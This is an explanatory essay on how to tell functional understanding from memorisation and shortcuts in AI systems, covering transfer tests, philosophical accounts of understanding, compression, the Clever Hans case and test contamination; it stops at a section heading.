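# Functional understanding in AI systems: how transfer tests, correct answers and the feeling of understanding differ as evidence

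## What is meant by understanding, transfer and the feeling of understanding

Functional understanding is understanding defined by what a person or machine can do with what it has learned, including under conditions that differ from those it learned in. A student who can solve only the problems in the textbook lacks it, as does a computer program that can answer only questions it has been given before. Teachers and psychologists have long distinguished understanding from rote learning. The distinction became important in computing once programs could produce fluent answers on most subjects, because a correct answer can be produced in very different ways. People also have a feeling of understanding, the experience of having grasped something, which may occur whether or not they have the ability. Correct answers, success under new conditions and the feeling of understanding are therefore separate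 pieces of evidence and should not be given equal weight.

### Two ways to learn addition

Suppose two computer systems learn to add whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 ordered pairs (47 + 36 and 36 + 47 count separately), and both systems get the same 8,000, picked at random, with the correct sums. These are the training data, the examples used to set a machine learning system's parameters, or adjustable internal numbers. One system stores every pair with its sum, like a table. The other learns to add the units, carry a one if they total ten or more, and then add the tens, as children do at school.

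Both systems score 100% on the 8,000 pairs they have seen, so that score does not distinguish them. The system with the carrying rule also gets the remaining 2,000 pairs right, but the table has no entries for them and can only guess. The possible sums run from 0 to 198, so a blind guess among these 199 numbers is right about 0.5% of the time. Always answering 99, the most common sum, would raise that to 1%. Storing particular examples and answers, as the table does, without a rule that yields new ones is called memorisation.

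A held-out test uses unseen examples drawn from the same source as the training data, and it is a standard check in machine learning. A system that only looks up stored pairs fails this test, but a slightly more elaborate one can score well. If a pair is missing, the system can look for the same two numbers in the opposite order. Four fifths of all pairs are in the table, so the swapped pair is usually there, and the score on unseen pairs rises from 0.5% to roughly 79%. If the system also tries the neighbouring pairs with the same total (for 47 + 36, these are 46 + 37 and 48 + 35), the score reaches about 99%. The system still cannot carry, but it can nearly always copy the answer from a swapped or neighbouring pair in the table.

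Suppose we now ask both systems for 347 + 286. The numbers are longer than any in the training data, but the knowledge needed is the same. This is a transfer test, which is a test whose conditions differ in a stated way from those of learning while the knowledge needed stays the same. Two three-digit numbers always add up to at least 200, and the table stops at 198, so swapping and copying can't produce the right answer. Only the system with the carrying rule has a rule to apply, and it might still fail if its version stops after two columns. We could not have detected that limit with the held-out test.

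A system could also pass a held-out test without being able to add if the questions were numbered in order of their sums. It could ignore the digits and use the question number to come close to the answer every time. The question number is a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the right answer in familiar examples but isn't what makes it right. The shortcut also works on the unseen questions because they come from the same numbered list. Testing the system on a shuffled list would expose the shortcut, because the question numbers would no longer follow the order of the sums.

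A lookup table can even score higher than a formula. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review of what the term might mean for AI, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite set of real measurements, and EQUATION computes distance as half of gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which the measurements reflect. Anyone going by that score would prefer the table, but EQUATION does better on times that are missing from it.

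### Large language models

Most of the current argument about machine understanding concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters) trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually then train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, using examples of instructions and good responses, and human ratings of its outputs. Some models are also trained to write out intermediate steps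 before answering. When someone uses the model, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that training does not produce a table of stored completions, and that the parameters stay fixed while people use the model.

Lin also insists that a claim specify which system it is about, the bare model or the product built around it. A language model with a calculator attached can add three-digit numbers, but that success should be credited to the combination. Lin's own example is GeneGPT, a language model connected to genomics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

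Real networks can be hard to classify as using either a look-up table or a carrying rule. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier studies of addition in language models found support both for general ability and for something like a look-up table. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly when the problems used unfamiliar symbols. Sometimes a model uses a method that isn't taught in school. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and the two results combine to give 95. Whether that counts as having learned addition depends partly on how well the method works beyond familiar cases, and partly on what one means by "understand".

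### Three senses of "it understands"

Someone who claims that a system understands addition may mean that it has certain abilities, such as finding new sums, spotting a wrong one, and working out how the total changes if one of the numbers goes up by ten. They may instead mean that it has a certain inner organisation, such as a working procedure for carrying, or that it has a certain experience, in which adding makes sense to it. Chen and colleagues call accounts of the first kind ability-based and accounts of the second kind model-based, and they treat experience as a further requirement that can be attached to either. They also add a requirement about history. On this view, an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949" is dealing with strawberries because the people who labelled its training pictures were looking at strawberries.

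A person can understand something in one of these senses but not in another. Chen and colleagues describe a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation although, we may suppose, their brain encodes information that matches it. This person has the right internal organisation but lacks the ability. A student who leaves a lecture with everything clear in their mind and then fails at the first exercise has the feeling of understanding without the ability. Chen and colleagues report that people's sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to their actual understanding. That is a point about evidence, and it leaves open whether something without conscious experience could understand at all. Some philosophers think it could not, or that it lacks what matters most. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, holds a related view. In Harvard University's July 2025 article *Does AI understand?*,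 she says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.

Much disagreement comes from mixing up these senses. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about which has the deeper understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks the score is a symptom of something inside the system and can mislead. More test results will not settle their argument, because they disagree about how the results relate to understanding. The same confusion could matter in practice. Whether a health authority should allow a therapy chatbot could depend on whether the chatbot understands anxiety, and the people deciding might each mean something different by "understands".

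### The functional claim, and whom to trust with an unfamiliar case

On the functional view, a system understands something when it can apply what it has learned to conditions different from those it learned under, in trials it could visibly fail. Lin roughly defines functional understanding as the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, which is similar but doesn't require that the system could visibly fail.

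A transfer test needs both new conditions and a visible way to fail. Anyone can check the answers from the table of sums on its 8,000 stored pairs, but the conditions haven't changed, so passing means little. A system that must write an essay on the beauty of arithmetic, having never seen such an essay, faces new conditions, but it is hard to say what would count as failure, and a reader who likes the prose may conclude that the system can add. Asking for 347 + 286 meets both requirements, because the tester can state what is new about the question and anyone can tell a wrong answer such as 623 from the correct 633.

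People who define understanding by inner organisation often accept much the same test for it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a domain and helps to predict and compress data from it, but lists success on particularly hard, previously unseen problems among the signs of such a model. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests AI systems for "world models" (stable internal frameworks for reasoning about some part of reality), also looks for the ability to generalise in unfamiliar conditions.

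These distinctions matter outside philosophy mostly because of trust. In a familiar case, a good record on similar cases is enough reason to trust a model, whatever lies behind that record. Queloz and Beckmann consider a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She may know that the model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses, but another model could reach the same score by relying on superficial cues. She could look for the model's record on relevantly similar patients, but which patients are relevantly similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is asking the model.

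Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about the process inside the model, since only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in a new one. This seems right as an ideal, but a doctor on a ward cannot inspect a neural network. Transfer tests offer her a partial substitute. If the model stays accurate when testers remove the usual cues or vary the presentation of a disease, she has better grounds for relying on it than 95% accuracy on familiar material would give her. She still has the problem with similarity, because testers have to choose which changes to test, and the patient may differ in a way that nobody thought of.

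We face the same problem with people and usually handle it without noticing. A high score on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify, is good evidence about a person partly because people who pass also tend to have the experience and general ability that legal work requires. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could score in the top 10% on the exam. That score may be genuine and still not justify the same trust, because we observed the link between passing the exam and handling a new client in people, and it may not hold for a model.

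### The dispute over language models

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022; published 2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey the positions researchers held around the time ChatGPT arrived. Until a few years before, they write, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand data the way people do. Language models divided them. Some researchers were impressed by the models' conversation and scores on tests of language understanding, and some of them expected larger networks and more data to produce human-level understanding. Others replied that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, so it can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. These critics also warned of the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, in which people readily attribute understanding to a machine that shows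 even a hint of humanlike language.

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 poll in which 480 language-processing researchers answered whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of these, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. People often rightly cite this as a measure of how split the field was, but the question was about what was possible in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that no existing model understood anything.

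Mitchell and Krakauer also show how a test score can be misleading. One benchmark included an argument for letting felons vote, about a person who stole a car at 17, and asked whether it fitted the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on questions of this type. Researchers then found that the mere presence of words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove such cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly chance. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that, with much larger models, any test might contain statistical patterns too subtle for people to notice that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. This is a strong reason to change the conditions of a test, but doing so is harder with these models, because a question that is new to a person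 may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the web.

The questions Mitchell and Krakauer left open fit the senses of "understands" quite well. They asked whether it is a category mistake to speak of understanding in a system that only associates words with other words, and whether the models build something like the concepts and causal mental models that people rely on. If not, they asked, could vast systems of correlations still yield abilities equivalent to human understanding, and would it then make sense to keep calling them shortcuts? Someone who holds the functional view would call the correlations understanding if they carry over to changed conditions as well as human concepts do, and shortcuts if they fail when the familiar cues are gone. Mitchell and Krakauer leaned towards recognising several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and asked for new methods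 to tell them apart.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues still call the field "deeply divided". They find that the evidence fits neither "stochastic parrot", the critics' name for a machine that strings words together without meaning, nor "full understander". Freeborn argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that deep learning systems often do understand, though short of the scientific ideal, and Keller and Eisenmann call outright dismissal premature. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), however, maintains that fluent text only gives the impression that an engine inside is applying rules.

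## Accounts of understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that understanding is not an experience or a process. In one of his examples, a man watches someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and announces that he can go on. At that moment he may have thought of a formula, noticed that the gaps between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or felt that the series was easy. None of these is his understanding, since he could have any of them and still get stuck. If he understands the series, he can write 41 next and carry on from there.

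Working out a number series is a process that takes a few seconds, but a person who has done so still understands the series afterwards, even when asleep and experiencing nothing. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in calling understanding an ability, a lasting attribute that enables a person to do certain things. He treats the feeling of understanding, which often accompanies this ability, as a separate and fallible sign of it.

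### Knowing what depends on what

According to Ylikoski, understanding consists of knowing what depends on what, which gives a person the ability to work out what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. Suppose the bedroom in a house is cold every evening. The thermostat, which turns the heating off once the air around it reaches a set temperature, is in the living room next to a lamp. Someone who understands the heating can warm the bedroom by moving the lamp. She can predict that the heating will run for hours if somebody opens the window beside the thermostat. She can also explain that the bedroom is cold because the lamp warms the thermostat and the heating goes off too early, and that the bedroom would have been warm with the lamp off.

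Control, prediction and explanation are Ylikoski's three ways of showing understanding, and all come in degrees. The more faults a person can repair in a heating system, and the wider and more precise her predictions about it, the better she understands it. Control can't be used to measure understanding of events that are in the past or out of reach, such as those in a distant star. Prediction has limits too. A lodger who has noticed that the bedroom is cold whenever someone reads in the living room may predict the cold perfectly without any idea that the lamp causes it.

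Ylikoski treats explanations as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He measures understanding by how many such questions a person can answer and how diverse they are, and in science he also requires the person to state the underlying principles. Diversity matters because a mistake can affect only a narrow range of questions. For example, some people turn a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster. This doesn't work with a simple on/off boiler, which heats at the same rate whatever the setting. Someone who thinks it does could correctly answer twenty questions about whether the heating will be on or off and still get the one about speed wrong.

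### Hills on understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills gave a more detailed list in 2009. She was writing about morality, where it seems to matter whether a person grasps why an act is wrong or has only taken someone's word for it, but the list also works for ordinary facts. Suppose a loaf did not rise because the baker killed the yeast by mixing it with nearly boiling water. For Hills, a person understands why the loaf did not rise if, in suitable circumstances, they can do the following.

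| Ability | With the loaf | Needs a similar but new case? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She follows the baker's account of the hot water | No |
| Explain it in her own words | She tells a friend what went wrong | No |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hearing that the water was nearly boiling, she concludes that the dough won't rise | No |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hearing that someone stirred yoghurt culture into nearly boiling milk, she concludes that it won't set | Yes |
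| Give the right reason for the fact | Seeing the flat loaf, she identifies the hot water as the cause | No |
| Give the right reason for a similar fact | Seeing milk that never became yoghurt, she works out that it was too hot when the culture went in | Yes |

A customer who hears and believes the baker's explanation knows why the loaf is flat. On Hills's view, the customer may still not understand why, because being told something does not usually give people the abilities in the table. The two about yoghurt are the hardest to get that way. Hills also requires the explanation to be right, so a person who blames the flour does not understand why the loaf is flat, however well she argues.

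Some philosophers deny that ability separates knowing why from understanding why. In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler argues that the difference lies in the information a person has. Someone who knows that Julien has hiccups because he ate his lunch quickly knows a cause, but to understand why he has them, they must also know how eating quickly is connected to hiccups. According to Lawler, people can learn at least some of these connections by being told, so understanding why need not be an achievement of the person who has it.

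Lawler's argument is directed at another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard, but it suggests a different test from Hills's. The tester would ask what hot water has to do with a flat loaf, and would accept the answer that heat kills yeast and that only living yeast makes the gas that raises dough. This is a sensible question for a person, but a correct answer from a language model is weak evidence of understanding because many cookery books give that explanation. Hills's new cases are better evidence about a model, even if Lawler is right about what understanding is. The tester would still need a case less familiar than yoghurt.

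### De Regt on skill with a theory

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt says in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that scientists understand phenomena by basing their explanations on intelligible theories, and that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. His 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, gives a test for intelligibility in the quantitative physical sciences, which a theory passes if scientists can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

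An everyday example is a football that someone pumps up in a warm kitchen and takes out into the snow. A person who can think of air as tiny particles hitting the inside of the football, harder and more often when it is warm, sees at once that the football will go soft, without calculating the pressure. Another person may be able to recite the gas law but not predict what will happen to the football.

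Since intelligibility depends on skills, the same theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another. De Regt devised the criterion for people, who find exact calculation slow. A computer could calculate the pressure to six decimal places without "seeing" anything. One could adapt the criterion by giving a system no numbers and asking only whether the pressure will rise or fall.

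De Regt also drops the requirement that the theory be true. *Scientific Understanding Truth or Dare* identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict how something will behave, rather than with a kind of knowledge. Air molecules are not really little hard balls, but the person with the football predicts well by treating them that way. De Regt argues that if understanding required true theories, we might have to conclude that scientists lack it in many, or even all, practical cases. A drawback of his view is that someone with a badly wrong theory can count as understanding, as long as the theory is intelligible and she predicts well with it.

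### Four tests on one circuit

Philosophers' lists of abilities are too general to use as tests. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson try to turn the idea of understanding as an ability into tests for AI systems. They propose four kinds of test, which involve predicting a phenomenon, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it. Their running example is a small electronic circuit that adds numbers.

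The circuit has three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It counts how many are on and gives the total as two binary digits, so 0 comes out as 00, 1 as 01, 2 as 10 and 3 as 11. The right-hand digit is the sum output and the left-hand digit is the carry output. Bieger and Thórisson add delays, so a change in an input takes time to reach the outputs.

**Prediction.** Suppose A and B are on and C is off. The total is 2, so the carry output will be 1 and the sum output 0. This is a forward inference, from causes to effects, and a system that understands the circuit should always get it right. But there are only eight combinations of inputs, so if there were no delays, a table with eight rows would cover them all.

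Now suppose the tester reveals only that the sum output is 1. The total must be odd, so either one input is on or all three are. If the carry output is 1, all three are on. If it is 0, only one is, and the outputs don't determine whether it is A, B or C. Because such backward inferences often leave several possibilities open, Bieger and Thórisson let a system give a set of answers, each with a degree of confidence. They also warn against reading too much into a failure, since a system may have an accurate model of the circuit but be unable to reason backwards or to output more than one answer.

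**Achieving a goal.** Here the system has to make the sum output 1 before a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit at 0 throughout. It controls A and B but can only watch C. It should turn on exactly one of A and B if C will arrive as 0, and leave both off if C will arrive as 1. The delays make this harder. If C takes four seconds to reach the part of the circuit where the signals meet, and A and B take one, the system has three seconds to respond after it sees C change. If C were the faster signal, an opponent controlling it could always change it too late for the system to react. A tester therefore has to make sure the task is possible before counting a failure as evidence that the system lacks understanding.

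**Explanation.** Bieger and Thórisson want a system to explain an event by picking out the causes that matter, at the level of detail the tester asked for. They would not accept a printout of everything it knows about a circuit as an answer to "why did that happen?" For example, an AND gate's output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If one input has been on all along and the other has just come on, a good explanation of the output's change names the second input. The tester can then ask follow-up questions to find the limits of the system's model. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a system that knows about tennis how it would play in microgravity.

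When they wrote, hardly any AI system could explain anything. Language models now give explanations on request, so this test is much easier to run but, for those models, less informative on its own. The tester can make it more informative by also checking whether the system acts on the circuit as its explanation implies it should.

In a re-creation task, the system has to build something that behaves in a specified way from the components it is given. Bieger and Thórisson's example is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The system has one AND gate and three NOT gates, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. It can reverse both inputs, feed them to the AND gate and reverse the result. The AND gate then outputs 1 only when both original inputs are 0, so the final output is 0 in that case and 1 in every other. A system that had only memorised the usual wiring of an OR gate could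 not use these parts unless it took them apart and rebuilt the usual design, which Bieger and Thórisson allow.

They regard prediction alone as the least thorough evaluation and recommend using all four tests. They argue that a system without understanding might pass one test but would be unlikely to pass all four. In their view, understanding a phenomenon means having accurate internal models of its parts and relations, and passing the tests is evidence of that understanding rather than what it consists of.

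### Whether competence is enough

Most people decide within a few minutes, without careful testing, whether to trust a mechanic. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, a September 2026 manuscript, Queloz and Beckmann argue that we have the concept of understanding because we need to make such decisions quickly.

We depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and we want to know whether they have what Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence, the stable and flexible ability to succeed across many situations. We can rarely establish this by watching them, because we see only a few jobs, mostly routine ones, and a mechanic who could not fix an unusual fault may have the same record on routine jobs as one who could. So we look for something that tends to produce robust competence and is easier to check. We ask the mechanic why the engine is overheating, and he says that a faulty valve may be keeping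 the coolant from circulating. Then we ask what would happen if he changed only the coolant. From a couple of good answers, we can infer a lot about how he would do on jobs we will never see. Good answers also suggest that he would be a good person to learn from, though Queloz and Beckmann admit that some people who understand a subject very well give terrible lectures.

According to Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis, we use the concept of understanding as a proxy to find robust competence. They distinguish the two because competence is a matter of behaviour and understanding is a matter of how a person's mind is organised, which can differ between people with the same record of success. Robust competence can also have sources other than understanding. Achilles is robustly competent in battle mostly because of his strength, speed and reflexes. Understanding is central to Kepler's robust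 competence, because he could predict where the planets would be by grasping the shape of their orbits.

Others see no reason to distinguish understanding from ability. Queloz and Beckmann cite Robert Brandom, who thinks understanding simply is practical mastery. He writes that a student of mathematics should practise the moves until she has mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of the notion of understanding worth caring about, in people and in AI.

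Someone on Koralus's side could point out that the questions to the mechanic also test performance, since he might get them wrong and nobody has observed his thinking directly. On this view, the questions are just a better sample of his competence than his past invoices. Ylikoski gives this some support. He accepts that an inner model may well be what causes a person to understand, but points out that we judge whether the model is correct by what the person can do, not the other way round. He therefore calls understanding a behavioural concept.

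That reply seems good as far as the evidence goes, since in ordinary life we have no other way to check. But it doesn't explain why two or three answers are such good evidence about cases we never asked about. Queloz and Beckmann can explain this. It is hard, "at least for human agents", to keep answering such questions well without a mental model of the engine, and a person who has that model will use it on the next job too. Their qualification matters because, as with the bar exam, what we can infer from a person's good answers may not hold for a language model trained on every repair manual. For the language model, we might need either many more trials under varied conditions or some knowledge of its internal workings.

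### Understanding as compression

Some researchers in computing think the inner organisation must be a form of compression. For them, to understand something is to describe it in less space than it would otherwise take up. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression". On this view, a person need not store what she can predict. Anyone who sees the pattern in a long string of the form ABABAB can replace it with the instruction to repeat AB, but a random string has no shorter description.

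Queloz and Beckmann state the idea with a standard formula. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to store some data as they stand, L(M) the number needed to store a model, and L(D|M) the number needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each total is at most 198 and fits in 8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes 80,000 bits. A short program that adds column by column and carries might take 2,000 bits, and because it is always right, nothing else needs to be stored. If the program got 100 pairs wrong, we would also need a list of corrections, with 14 bits to identify each pair and 8 bits for its correct answer. That would add 2,200 bits, for a total of 4,200, which is still about a twentieth of the table's size.

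Many models give probabilities rather than definite answers. The number of bits needed to store an outcome is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An outcome with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Less storage is therefore needed when the model gives high probabilities to what actually happens.

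This idea appeals to people who build language models because training a network to give the actual next token a higher probability is the same as training it to compress text. Ilya Sutskever, while he was chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. He gave the example of a detective story, where a model has to follow the facts, lies and motives to predict reliably whom the detective will name at the end.

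Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding makes compression possible, but they deny that the two are identical. They compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions, which he compiled over decades. Kepler reduced the records to three laws, which let him work out the later positions of Venus from a few observations. A stenographer could also shorten the records by copying them in shorthand, but would know no more than before about where Venus will be next month.

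Queloz and Beckmann credit the stenographer with finding structure in the notation, such as terms that recur, whereas Kepler found structure in the motion of the planets. A program that makes .zip files likewise exploits repeated strings and common symbols in a text, with no grasp of the subject. We therefore can't tell what a system has understood just from knowing that it compresses its data. A language model may have picked up which words tend to occur together, or English grammar, or something about the world that the text describes.

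The shortest vocabulary isn't always the best. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest with a single operator, ↑, meaning "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. The smaller vocabulary reduces L(M), but the longer statements increase L(D|M) and cancel the saving. This makes the single operator a poor choice for everyday reasoning, although discovering that one operator is enough took insight into logic.

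A learner can also compress only the data it already has, and the pattern it uses may not hold for new data. In the addition example, using the question numbers as a shortcut would compress the ordered list very well but wouldn't help with a shuffled one.

### How the accounts would mark the same system

Ylikoski, Hills, de Regt, Bieger and Thórisson, and Queloz and Beckmann would all want a test to include cases the learner has not simply stored, with answers the tester can check, and some questions about what would happen if something were different. But they would often disagree about what mark the learner should get.

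A hypothetical network has learned about the adding circuit only from recordings of the circuit's signals. It can predict the circuit's outputs and make the circuit produce requested outputs, even after engineers change the delays to lengths that were not in the recordings, but it cannot produce words or diagrams.

Koralus would be satisfied, provided the network's competence is robust. Ylikoski would say that the network understands the circuit, and would measure how well by the range of changes it can handle. But he would deny it scientific understanding because it cannot state any principles. Hills would say it does not understand the circuit, since it cannot explain anything in its own words. De Regt would ask what theory it is using, and it is hard to say whether a network's parameters amount to one. Bieger and Thórisson would say it meets their criteria for prediction and achieving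 goals. They would also let it try to explain by acting instead of speaking, for instance by switching the one input that made the difference.

Queloz and Beckmann would not hold the network's lack of an explanation against it. They accept that a chess grandmaster's sense of a position can rest on a model that she can't put into words. They also think that people favour short, elegant principles partly because they have to teach and earn the trust of others. A network trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, meaning great predictive power in a form too complicated to communicate. They would still want to know whether the network's internal workings reflect the structure of the circuit or only regularities in the recordings.

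Different accounts would lead to different assessments of a language model that explains the circuit perfectly in English but cannot set the outputs once the delays change. Lawler could grant that it has the information needed to understand why the carry output came on. Ylikoski would find its understanding shallow because it can handle so few changes, and Bieger and Thórisson would fail it on achieving goals. Hills would credit it with the abilities to follow and repeat an explanation but not with those that involve new cases.

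A system might treat electric current as water flowing through pipes and, on that basis, predict every output of a circuit correctly. De Regt could say that the system understands the circuit, because it has the skill to use its theory. Hills would say that it does not understand why the outputs change, because its explanation is false.

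## Why a correct answer is not enough

A fence 30 metres long needs a post every 3 metres, with one at each end. That makes 10 gaps and 11 posts. A student who answers 11 may have worked this out, but she may also have guessed, or remembered the answer from last week's worksheet. If the question is multiple choice and her teacher usually puts the right answer third, she may have ticked the third box without reading the question. Or she may have made two mistakes, getting 11 when she divided 30 by 3 and then forgetting the extra post at the end.

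So she could have reached 11 by guessing, remembering the answer, using a shortcut, or making errors that cancel out, and the answer alone doesn't show which. If the teacher makes the fence 60 metres long and shuffles the options, the correct answer becomes 21. Remembering 11 now gives the wrong answer, and knowing to pick the third box no longer helps. If she forgets the extra post again but divides correctly, she gets 20. A lucky guess could still be right, so the teacher needs to ask more than one question.

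### Clever Hans

The standard example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, use a calendar and recognise musical notes, and he gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud look unlikely. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined the case and reported finding no tricks. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, although the report did not claim that.

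Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Berlin's Psychological Institute, tested the horse that autumn and described the results in *Clever Hans* (1911 in English). He compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. In other tests, large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner.

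| Task | What Pfungst varied | Correct with the cue | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Whether the questioner knew the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | Whether the questioner knew the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number | Whether Hans could see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up, usually without knowing it and by a barely visible amount, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

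The variety of Hans's subjects impressed people, but it was poor evidence of understanding because the same head movement worked for arithmetic, spelling and music. The cue could also come from someone the testers had overlooked. Hans once gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the answers for those four.

Animal researchers have known about this danger for a century, but in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complained that too many papers without proper controls for accidental cues were still getting through peer review.

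A computer program later made a similar mistake about pictures of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both did very well on a standard test with categories such as horses, cars and trains. The researchers used a method that marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a decision. For one classifier, a neural network, these were the horse and its rider. For the other, an older type of program, the most important part was often the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the program's classification of the picture as a horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program classified the car as a horse.

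The standard test had missed this because its horse pictures had the same tags. Words can also be cues, like the "not" that helped BERT. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (2019) describes a conversation task in which cues in the earlier exchanges were enough to guess the right answer up to 84% of the time.

A cue that looks strange to us may still be a good one. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) imagines a network that succeeds on a huge scientific data set by using features that no human has a concept for yet, and that hold well beyond that data set. A tester who called every unfamiliar cue a shortcut would underrate this network. It would be better to check whether the cue still works when conditions change.

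### What repeated success can show

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a correct answer should change our minds. The rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the system understands ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not).

Suppose a system either understands a topic or is guessing, and we initially consider these equally likely, so the odds of understanding are 1 to 1. For simplicity, assume that a system that understands is always right. A guesser choosing among four options is right a quarter of the time. One correct answer is therefore four times as likely from a system that understands, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three correct answers raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

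Suppose the alternative to understanding is a shortcut that gives the right answer to 95% of familiar questions. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the system understands by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. After 20 correct answers in a row, the odds are only about 2.8 to 1, a probability of about 74%. We would need about 81 in a row to be as confident as three correct answers made us when the alternative was guessing.

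But suppose we change the questions so that the shortcut does no better than chance. If we start again from even odds, three correct answers now raise the probability that the system understands to about 98.5%. We have to change the conditions to rule out a shortcut, because asking more questions of the same kind soon rules out luck but nothing else.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If we had started with odds of 1 to 99 because we thought understanding unlikely, three correct answers to changed questions would raise the probability to only about 39%. If a system that understands also gets 5% of familiar questions wrong, correct answers to those questions are no evidence against the shortcut. We can only disable a shortcut if we have some idea what it is. The men who examined Hans in 1904 relied on the circus manager to spot the signals that trainers use, so they missed the head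 movement.

Repetition helps even less when answers are memorised. A system that has stored the test gets everything right, as the table of sums does, so even a thousand correct answers don't distinguish it from a system that understands. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Language models are especially prone to it because people post exam questions and solutions on the web.

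Contamination can inflate a score without making it perfect. Suppose 40% of a test's questions were in the training data, and a model gets all of those right and half of the others. Its score is 70%, although it can answer only half of the questions that are new to it. Developers can search the training data for exact copies of test questions, but this won't find translated or reworded ones. Testers can also write new questions after training. That deals with memorised answers, but new questions that follow the old pattern may still contain the same shortcut.

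### How many questions a test needs

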